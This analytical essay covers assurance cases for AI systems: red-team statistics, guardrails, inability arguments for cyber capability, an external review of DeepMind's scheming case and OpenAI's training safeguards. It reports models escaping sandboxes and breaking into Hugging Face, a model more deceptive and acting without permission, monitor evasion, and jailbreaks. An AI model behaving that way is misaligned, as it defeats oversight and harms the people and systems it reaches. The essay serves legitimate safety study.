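The small case for the gateway left evasion open as a defeater. Suppose the company hires a team to rework malicious files until the filter passes them. The team has the same access as the group in the threat model, so it learns only whether its code has run. It starts with 40 malicious files that the filter blocks and may make up to 250 attempts with each. Every variant must still do its damage, since a file that no longer works is no threat. The team gets 6 of the 40 past the filter.

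The company should count by campaign, and by that measure the result is poor, because 15 per cent of the campaigns succeeded. The count by file looks excellent, with fewer than one in a thousand variants passing, but it leaves out what happens when a group reuses a file that passed. If a group succeeds on its 250th attempt and then mails 2,000 copies of that file, it has delivered 2,001 of its 2,250 attachments, or 89 per cent, while the limit in the top claim is one in a thousand.

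The evasion claim should therefore cover campaigns with a stated number of attempts. But the threat model sets no limit on how many messages the group can send, so the company also needs either a way to stop a campaign at around 250 attempts or a much longer exercise. Even if the team had failed with all 40 files, the next attacker might know a method that the team did not.

Proofs can rule out some methods of attack. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert, a tool that can prove that fog below a given level will not cause a wrong answer on any image in the verification set. For a mail filter, the proof would have to cover changes that leave malicious code working, and these changes can be very large. If the developers build the filter so that extra content can only raise a file's score, no amount of added harmless text can get a blocked file through. The group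 can still encrypt or rewrite the code, which the proof does not cover.

### An early security case for language models

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to put such arguments into GSN. They assume that some attacks will succeed and want a case that can record those attacks and adapt to them.

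They place protections, called guardrails, in five layers: the interface where users enter text, a check on the input, the model, a check on the output, and whatever receives the output downstream. A login or character limit belongs at the interface, and a sandbox for running generated code belongs downstream. The assurance case belongs in a "meta-layer" above these, where the developers reason about incidents, report them and revise the guardrails.

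The first example is an LLM that works with code, such as by translating programs from Python to C. The top goal is that the system is robust to attack. Software tests check that a translated program still does what the original did, and code libraries check the result for common vulnerabilities. The second example concerns ordinary language, which has no such test of correctness. It distinguishes attacks that people write by hand, such as jailbreaks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, from attacks that a program generates. The defenses against generated attacks are a filter on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a filter that paraphrases suspicious input.

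Both diagrams show defeaters as counter-claims attached to the goals they threaten. In the code example, one counter-claim is that an attacker may switch context or construct complicated edge cases that the guardrails miss. In the language example, a developer can install a guardrail based on a rough estimate of its value, then add each weakness they discover to the argument, along with the response to it. If a weakness can be fixed only by the LLM's supplier retraining the model, the developer adds restrictions in the meantime.

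This keeps unresolved attacks visible to a reviewer, whereas a list of guardrails would not. But Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues do not measure how well the guardrails work. They also specify no failure rate, attacker or number of attempts in their top goals, so it is hard to say what result would refute those goals.

### Templates and bought-in models

AMLAS fits LLMs badly. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for single-purpose models, and a company that rents a general-purpose model usually cannot inspect the training data or the development log. The company therefore has little evidence for AMLAS's data and learning stages.

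McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns a model's general hazards, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in the setting where people use it. Traditional engineering deals with downstream safety. Habli and colleagues cover both in one argument, using AMLAS for single-purpose models and a separate branch, organised by capability, for general-purpose ones. They warn that developers rarely specify the context of a general-purpose model, although safety depends on it, and that arguments for such models are at an early stage and have had no independent scrutiny. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, consider engineers who must build closed-source models into safety-critical products, and find that these models' development can be too complex for the established, context-specific methods.

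Suppliers could provide some of the missing evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers ship a component safety case with each model, as suppliers in other safety-critical markets do. The safety case would cover one identified configuration and give the conditions of use under which its claim holds, what the customer must do to maintain those conditions, and how reliable the component is.

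*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) offers a more general set of templates. The paper reviews 112 studies, classifies the claims, arguments and evidence used in AI safety cases, and presents four reusable patterns. These cover hazards that people discover only in testing, comparisons where no correct answer exists, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on numerical thresholds. The literature search excluded most security research, so a security team would have to add its own account of the attacker.

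Lee and colleagues tried the comparison pattern on a government pilot in which an LLM replaced one of the two people who score tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, two people were inconsistent with each other 3.0 per cent of the time, and a person and the LLM were inconsistent 2.8 per cent of the time. That difference is less than half a tender, so it is not evidence of improvement. If the acceptance limit of 5 per cent applies to the difference between the two rates, as the pattern's formula implies, the new process could have been inconsistent 8 per cent of the time and still passed. Consistency would also be a poor measure for a mail gateway, because two filters that miss the same file are consistent with each other.

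### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not named, but presumably counts as a misleading input. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues report that the Act contains at least 20 duties concerning security, safety or robustness, including Article 73's duty to report serious incidents.

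The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These duties probably would not apply to the gateway's filter because, under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

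Providers of high-risk systems must go through a conformity assessment, supported by a file that documents the system, its data, its tests and its security measures. The Act does not require an assurance case, but it does require measures that are appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and a list of measures cannot show that they are appropriate. An assurance case also sets out the attacker the measures must stop, how each test supports its claim, and which doubts remain, such as the one about the gateway's test files.

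### Good process and good behaviour

A careful team can still produce a bad filter, so logs and data checks of the team's work don't by themselves show how well the filter will detect attacks. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* uses verification results to show that a model meets its requirements, and records of data and training to increase confidence in the argument.

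Process evidence is most useful for ruling out reasons a good test result could be misleading. Suppose the company's 10,000 malicious test files are all files that older security products had caught, and the filter missed 4 of them. Another 50 malicious files got past both the older products and the filter, so nobody labelled them malicious or included them in the test. The filter therefore missed 54 of 10,050 files, or about 0.5 per cent, which is more than five times the limit. A record of how the test files were selected would expose the problem. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) notes more generally that an argument can overestimate safety if it ignores the quality of the test data or use outside the intended scope. Such records take effort, and *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023) found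 no tool that specifically helped data scientists produce this evidence in the software they use every day.

Habli and colleagues describe a project in which following AMLAS changed a model's behaviour. A team was training a model to recommend treatment for sepsis, including the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and identified sudden changes of dose as a hazard. Its first model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, against 3 per cent for clinicians with the same patients. The team then altered the model's inputs and added a penalty for large changes during training, and the figure fell to 8 per cent. AMLAS helped the team trace the hazard to the training objective, but the claim about the model's behaviour still depends on the measurement. Even the improved model recommended large changes nearly three times as often as the clinicians did.

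Paterson and colleagues have no such figures for AMLAS as a whole. An independent team has applied it to emergency braking for pedestrians, and a group that included one of its developers has applied it to wildfire alerts. AMLAS is therefore usable, but its developers are still evaluating how effective it is. They also regard setting precise metrics and justifying the data requirements as open questions.

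The value of process evidence also depends on the type of attack. A record of careful training is only weak evidence that the filter resists evasion, so the company needs results from people who attacked it. Records matter more than tests for poisoning, because a test set is unlikely to contain the attacker's secret trigger.

### When the model changes

All this evidence is about one version of the filter. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues accept that further training of an LLM would require new evidence about its guardrails, and Paterson and colleagues want developers to repeat the deployment checks for every update. After the company retrains the gateway's filter, it has to repeat the detection test and the attack exercise. The records of the old training files still hold, as does the evidence on mail routing and quarantine if that software is unchanged.

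Lee and colleagues' pattern for changing systems requires an update to have a controlled procedure with a way to roll back, a comparison with the previous version, running indicators that stay within set limits, and a record of approval. The comparison should show no statistically significant degradation, which is too weak a test for the gateway. If the old filter missed 4 of 10,000 test files and the new one misses 8, the difference could easily be chance, so the new filter passes. Yet with 8 misses, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that the miss rate is below about 1.4 in a thousand, which is too high to support the claim. Even five misses would have been too many. The company should test each version against the claim itself, and on fresh files, since the developers may have trained the new version on the four that the old one missed.

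Suppliers can also change a model without telling anyone. Lee and colleagues give this as one reason an assurance case for an AI system cannot assume that the configuration stays fixed. A company that runs the filter on its own machines can compare the model's digital fingerprint with the tested version's and refuse to load any model that doesn't match. If the supplier runs the filter, the company can use the contract to require notice of changes, and can submit the same test files every day. A different score would reveal a change, but identical scores would not prove that the filter treats every other file as before.

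*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a case specify the model version and context for which it is valid, and list the events that should reopen it. These include model updates, changes in how people use the system, and new intelligence about threats, so a case may need revision even when the model has not changed. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue. This hazard emerged after clinicians began to use the tool, and its developers then revisited the hazard analysis.

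The time needed to gather new evidence limits how often the company can update the filter. If an attack exercise takes six weeks and the supplier releases a new filter every week, each version is out of date before the company has finished attacking it. The company can install only the versions that have been through the full exercise and miss some newer malware, or install every version after a quick test and depend more on its guards. Evidence that still holds after retraining makes this choice easier. If the filter's design prevents padding from ever lowering a file's score, every later version with the same design has that property. A rule that keeps received mail out of the training data also protects each version for as long as the supplier follows it.

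## Arguing from what the model is unable to do

A general-purpose LLM has no single task to test it on, and some of its users will be criminals. The group that attacks the gateway might ask an LLM to rework its files. Developers have mostly justified releasing such models with a third kind of argument, that the model is too weak at the harmful task to make a difference.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sketches an inability argument for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The argument is that the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. If that is true, it does not matter whether the safeguards work.

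### A template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed an inability argument for cyberattacks in CAE notation in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They were from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. They offered the template as a proof of concept and did not apply it to a particular model.

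The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. What counts as "unacceptable" is still a judgement, because nobody can yet reliably convert test scores into a probability of harm. The template then separates conventional attacks from those unlike any seen before.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker. The developer needs to evaluate only the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

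Nobody can test a model on a working power grid, so evaluators use proxy tasks. In a "capture the flag" exercise, they hide a string of characters in a test system, and the solver has to hack the system to find it. One set of exercises tests whether the solver can find vulnerabilities, and another tests whether the solver can exploit them. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices would score with only internet search to help them.

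Evaluators can then measure the model, for example by having volunteers attempt the tasks with its help or by having it work as an agent, taking actions by itself. In either case, they have to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. At its most demanding, elicitation means improving the prompts, adding tools and training the model further until extra effort brings little gain.

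The argument makes four inferences, and Goemans and colleagues list doubts about each.

| Inference | What has to be true | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| From the test score to the model's ability at the task | Evaluators got at least as much out of the model as the attacker could | A state may have better training data than the evaluators |
| From the task to the real attack | Any model that could help with the real attack would pass the task | Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly |
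| From the easiest attacks to all conventional ones | The developer has identified the easiest attacks | Governments may keep some methods secret |
| From conventional attacks to all attacks | The developer would notice a novel attack and respond in time | Harm may come too quickly, and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product |

The second row contains the central inference. If the model could help with the real attack, it would pass the task. It fails the task, and therefore it cannot help with the real attack. The logic is valid, so the dispute is about whether the first premise is true.

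Goemans and colleagues also point out that the template measures whether AI makes attackers more skilled, but not whether it lets them attack more often. For the gateway, the number of attacks could matter more, because the criminal group already knows how to rework a file.

### When a model passes the tasks

If the model passes the proxy tasks, the second premise, that it fails them, is false. The model may still be unable to help attack a power grid. Under the first premise, every dangerous model would pass, but harmless models may pass too, since an exercise designed to have a solution may be easier than attacking a defended network. The developer could therefore set more realistic tasks and argue again from those. But the developer can no longer argue that the model can't help with hard attacks because it can't help with easy ones. If the model can help with the easiest attacks, the developer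 has to test it separately on harder ones.

OpenAI has reached this point with its strongest models. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes and also needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

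In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model, Astra, and paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. An inability argument fails at this stage, before anyone has proved the model dangerous, because the developer has to support the claim that the model "cannot" cause the harm. On 1 September, OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model for cybersecurity.

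Test scores alone give a mixed picture of the change. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026), a Greek news report, gives results from two hacking tests. On the first, Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol, previously OpenAI's strongest model for cyber work, scored 5.5 per cent. On the second, Astra scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 per cent, with Astra using fewer resources. A developer with only the first test would have had a strong inability argument for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for Astra. The second test suggests steady progress from one model to the next.

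InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports stronger evidence. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. These tests used real software, so it matters much less whether a proxy task resembles it. The evidence is also stronger because a single success refutes a claim of inability, while even a long run of failures can only support one.

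One of the template's assumptions is also outdated. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described autonomous attacks by AI systems as speculative and left loss of control to a separate safety case. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation evaded their isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. Astra was not involved. The incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so it could have been omitted from both safety cases on the assumption that the other covered it.

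Developers can still use inability arguments for weaker models, and for harms that even the strongest models are far from being able to cause. For Astra and cyberattacks, OpenAI has to argue from safeguards.

### What a safeguards argument has to show

Goemans and colleagues describe two alternatives to an inability argument. One is a control argument, that the model cannot cause the harm given the safeguards around it. The other is a trustworthiness argument, that the model could cause the harm but will consistently behave well. OpenAI relies on both for Astra. It has trained the model to refuse advanced hacking requests, and plans to give fuller access first to selected defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that the company will also monitor Astra for signs that it has broken through its safeguards. Financial Express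 reports that OpenAI has concluded that these measures reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release.

To support that conclusion, a safety case first has to show that the safeguards cover every route to the dangerous capability. Refusals may stop a customer who asks for help with an attack, but a thief who copies the model's weights can train the refusals away, so the case also needs a claim about the security of the weights. It needs a further claim to cover a model that acts harmfully inside the developer's own network, because there may be no malicious request to refuse.

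The safeguards also have to withstand repeated attempts to get around them. In a paper of 13 November 2026, the AI developer Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a request at first but grant it after the user gradually changes the context. A high refusal rate therefore has the same weakness as the filter's score on past files.

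If a safeguard fails, somebody has to notice in time to stop the harm. Monitors often read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons step by step before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, devotes more than 25 pages to this kind of monitoring, including tests of whether the model can evade a monitor. InfoQ reports that the card records a substantial decline in how well the monitoring works. This decline is a serious problem for a safeguards argument because Astra is also OpenAI's first Critical model.

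Good behaviour in one version may not carry over to the next either. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to press ahead without permission. The tests caught the problem, but they also showed that a trustworthiness argument for the earlier model could not simply be reused for the new one.

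Finally, someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group assesses the safeguards and management makes the decision. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise. A competitor's decision might then make previously unacceptable safeguards acceptable. A safety case should therefore record the standard the company applied when it approved the model.

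### An outside review of DeepMind's case

Developers write these arguments about their own products and have a commercial interest in the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes an attempt to check one from outside. The six reviewers, supervised by Stephen Barrett, came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, clarified the safety case's top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little involvement.

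The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way when deployed inside the company. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in.
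2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The evidence for the second premise is that the model performed poorly in evaluations on tasks used as proxies for the two abilities.

The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns. They then examined its scope and logic, and built their own model of the system because DeepMind had not published one. Next they traced possible routes to severe harm, looked for counterexamples and weighed the evidence. They finished with three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment.

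The reviewers' most damaging finding concerns the first premise. DeepMind supports it by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers cite two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

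The reviewers' definition of severe harm starts at $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The Knight Capital loss falls short of this, but the CrowdStrike losses exceed it. The CrowdStrike harm happened without anyone hiding anything, because the update went out through a trusted channel and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. If a model with similar access could do the same, its poor scores for stealth would no longer show that it is safe, and the case would depend entirely on its lack of situational awareness. The reviewers found that the sources DeepMind cites do not establish how much situational awareness severe harm requires.

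Other concerns were about what the case covers. DeepMind does not define severe harm or say whether the "model" includes tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. It is also unclear whether the case covers a person who misuses a scheming model. The reviewers found that the evaluations give moderate support to the claim that the model lacks the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks them in deployment.

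The reviewers also noticed that DeepMind's safety case depends on the model lacking abilities that DeepMind will be working to improve, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful.

They recommend that a developer state which decision the case supports, define the harm and the system, supply its hazard analysis, and identify the weakest parts of the argument. Reviewers should assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment, and individually before discussing them, to avoid groupthink. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

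Some of the criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case for one or had published it only as research. They credit DeepMind with unusual openness and attribute the gaps to the state of the field. The reviewers included Robin Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, so their conclusion that the method worked well is not independent. The CrowdStrike example, however, is persuasive regardless of the method that produced it.

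Slow review is another problem. One round took three months, whereas OpenAI had prepared and cancelled a successor to Astra within a month of Astra's launch.

### The safety engineers' objection

In one of their counter-cases, the reviewers argue that tests of the finished product cannot justify deployment without evidence about the process and organisation behind it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York extend this criticism to most safety cases for frontier AI. They argue that AI developers and alignment researchers, who study how to make models act as intended, have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the method.

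In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is retired. Frontier developers tend to finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine against bird strikes, but they consider it safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the test is only one check on those decisions.

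They add that advocates of safety cases for AI usually cite the success of safety cases elsewhere. That success does not support the advocates' argument if AI developers do not adopt the techniques behind it.

One of their specific criticisms concerns how the cyber template treats novel attacks. Goemans and colleagues support their claim about these attacks directly with evidence of monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan, with no argument linking this evidence to the claim. The omission matters because monitoring and an emergency plan could show that the developer would limit the damage from a novel attack, but not that the model is unable to help with one. An explicit argument would have to acknowledge this difference and state how quickly the developer must respond.

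Feakins and colleagues would start with a risk assessment. Developers would identify hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, and control and monitor each hazard throughout the model's life. For example, they might change the training to limit what a model learns about chemical or biological weapons. Before anyone builds a new design, managers might also consider whether it would improve performance but make the model's reasoning harder to follow. The decline in Astra's monitorability suggests that this is a practical question.

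Goemans and colleagues partly anticipated the criticism. They acknowledged that decisions before deployment matter but chose to concentrate on deployment, and they expected later safety cases to inform whether to start or continue training. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases is bad for people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Like him, they dislike cases written at the end to confirm a decision, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

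Another possible defence of the inability argument is that if a model truly cannot find a vulnerability, how carefully its developers worked makes no difference to that risk. This defence is reasonable for a model that falls far below the threshold on every test. Near the threshold, a small error in the tests could reverse the conclusion, so the developer needs other evidence, such as which tasks the model was trained on. The engineers' objection is therefore strongest for the most capable models, which are the subject of frontier safety cases.

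### Making the case before training continues

The Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI had not released, so a safety case written for deployment would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to become a full safety case, but it acknowledges that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

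The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's technical guidelines, and thezvi outlines those on operations and incidents. The guidelines are mostly a list of practices. The right-hand column of this table lists a claim that each group of practices could support.

| Area | What OpenAI recommends | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Remove tasks that reward cheating; penalise attempts to exploit the test environment; track whether the model recognises tests; hide its reasoning from automated graders | Training does not reward the model for breaking rules or disguising its reasoning |
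| Containment | Use saved versions of the model to attack its own sandbox and the surrounding network, then close the gaps | No agent in this run can reach the internet |
| Monitoring | Detect misaligned actions live, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically; keep records that nobody can alter | The developer will stop a harmful action before it causes damage |
| Operations | Record dissent; obtain approval from senior leaders; keep the ability to pause and roll back; list the remaining risks | The people who approved the run understood the objections and accepted the remaining risk |
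| Incidents | Find the root cause, report it internally and disclose it publicly | The developer has corrected the cause of each known failure |

A developer could follow every recommendation and still fail to contain a model. Shortly before OpenAI published the guidelines, one of its agents got through a gap in the internet restrictions during training and queried a public chatbot, even though the company had strengthened its controls after the July attack. To support the containment claim, a safety case would need to report how the testers attacked the sandbox, for how long and with what results. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

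Thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants more people to be able to stop a run, and he wants attempted violations to count as incidents even if the safeguards prevent them. If only successful violations counted, a strong sandbox could hide a model's bad behavior until the sandbox failed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported further changes on 18 November. The company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. During training it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it is less certain of the model's alignment at that stage. It has cut training systems off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. The network barrier resembles the guards that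 Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, since engineers can check it without understanding the model. Monitoring that depends on the model's chain of thought does not have this advantage.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed common standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit, and the criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Developers would then be imposing some of a model's inabilities as well as testing for them.

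Such a limit needs a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still become much better at hacking. OpenAI has published perplexity values for its own models, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

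## How much test results can prove about a model

Everyone who assures AI-based systems uses test results, but some rely on them much more than others. Tests of the learned component count for little under the dependability perspective, while AMLAS treats them as the main evidence that a model meets its targets, and an inability argument depends on them almost entirely. Statistics can settle part of this disagreement by setting a limit on what a given number of tests can show, even if the model passes them all.

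### The rule of three

Suppose a filter misses a fraction p of malicious files, and testers run it on n malicious files drawn at random from those it will receive in service. The chance that it catches them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, the testers can rule out every value of p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The highest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and is about 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 tests without a miss, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the filter misses at most one malicious file in 1,000. A limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a miss.

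*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to test suites that check LLMs for harmful answers. The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 questions.

| True failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out | Chance of passing all 2,100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 98% |

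A model that fails once in 10,000 questions would therefore probably pass the whole suite. Kaur concludes that current suites are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones. The paper is a single-author preprint that assumes the models' failure rates rather than measuring them, but the figures in the table do not depend on those assumptions.

Airliners have to meet limits far below anything in the table, so engineers rely on their understanding of the design as well as on tests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without a failure give it only about an even chance of running another n hours without one. If their understanding of the design had already made them 95 per cent confident that it contained no critical faults, the same n hours make another 10n failure-free hours likely. They can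 then approve a few aircraft for a few months and use that experience to justify the next period. Engineers have no comparable prior confidence in a learned filter.

### Independent and representative tests

The rule of three also assumes that each test is independent. Malicious files often come in families, because attackers produce many variants of the same program, and a filter that catches one variant will probably catch the rest. Kaur uses a standard approximate correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the gateway's 10,000 test files came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 2,940 independent files. Even with no misses, that is slightly too few to support a limit of one in a thousand.

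Testers also have to count failures in the right unit. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Kaur points out that the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, so they tested 1,640 answers but did not report how many were bad. Users receive individual answers, and readers cannot calculate the failure rate per answer from the published figures.

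The files must also resemble those the filter will process. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of American warplanes in the Second World War, which came back with more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour on the engines, because planes hit there had mostly not come back. A collection of malicious files that somebody caught is biased in the same way, because it omits the files that escaped detection.

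If testers know how the test set differs from real use, they can correct for it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes and weighting each class by how often it is expected to occur in service. Suppose 500 of the gateway's test files were archives, and three of the four misses were among them. The filter would then have missed 0.6 per cent of the archives and about 0.01 per cent of the other files. If archives make up 30 per cent of the malicious files in real mail, the overall miss rate would be about 0.19 per cent, nearly twice the limit. These rates are estimates rather than upper bounds, so the true rate could be higher.

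### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Weighting works only if the mix of files is fairly stable. Once a criminal group notices that archives get through more often, it can send only archives, and the miss rate rises to 0.6 per cent. It can then keep only the archives that worked. The miss rate now depends on how well the group searches as well as on the filter, so testing past files cannot put an upper limit on it, however many are tested.

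The company can hire a red team to act as the attacker and search for files that pass. Each attempt builds on the last, so the attempts are not independent tests. Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial, and would count another only if somebody started again from scratch. Even if all 40 campaigns in the company's earlier exercise had failed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of campaigns that succeed would have been about 7 per cent. The true bound would be higher, because the same people ran all 40 and took what they learned from one to the next.

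Supporting a claim that at most one campaign in a thousand succeeds would require about 3,000 failed campaigns, or 75 exercises of this size. At six weeks each, those exercises would take more than eight years.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment, however extensive, can rule out an attacker who leaves a system alone until the assessors approve it and then acts. The backdoor in the mail filter poses a similar problem. After approval, the company can limit the damage only by continuing to monitor the filter or by restricting what an attacker can do.

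### Weighing a clean result

A red-team exercise can still be good evidence, even though it is too small to establish a low failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence with a confirmation measure. One such measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for codebreaking, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where C is the claim and E is the evidence. P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. With logarithms to base 2, the answer is in bits. Zero bits means that the evidence is equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind.

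Suppose the claim is that the filter resists evasion, and a red team finds nothing. If the claim is true, the team would find nothing with probability 0.95. If the claim is false, a weak team might still find nothing with probability 0.6. The ratio is 0.95/0.6 ≈ 1.58, or about 0.66 bits. Someone who thought the claim as likely to be true as false should raise their probability from 0.5 to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6) ≈ 0.61.

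If a much better team would overlook a real weakness with probability only 0.05, the likelihood ratio is 19, or about 4.2 bits, and the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.95. Both teams would report finding nothing, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely each team was to find a real weakness.

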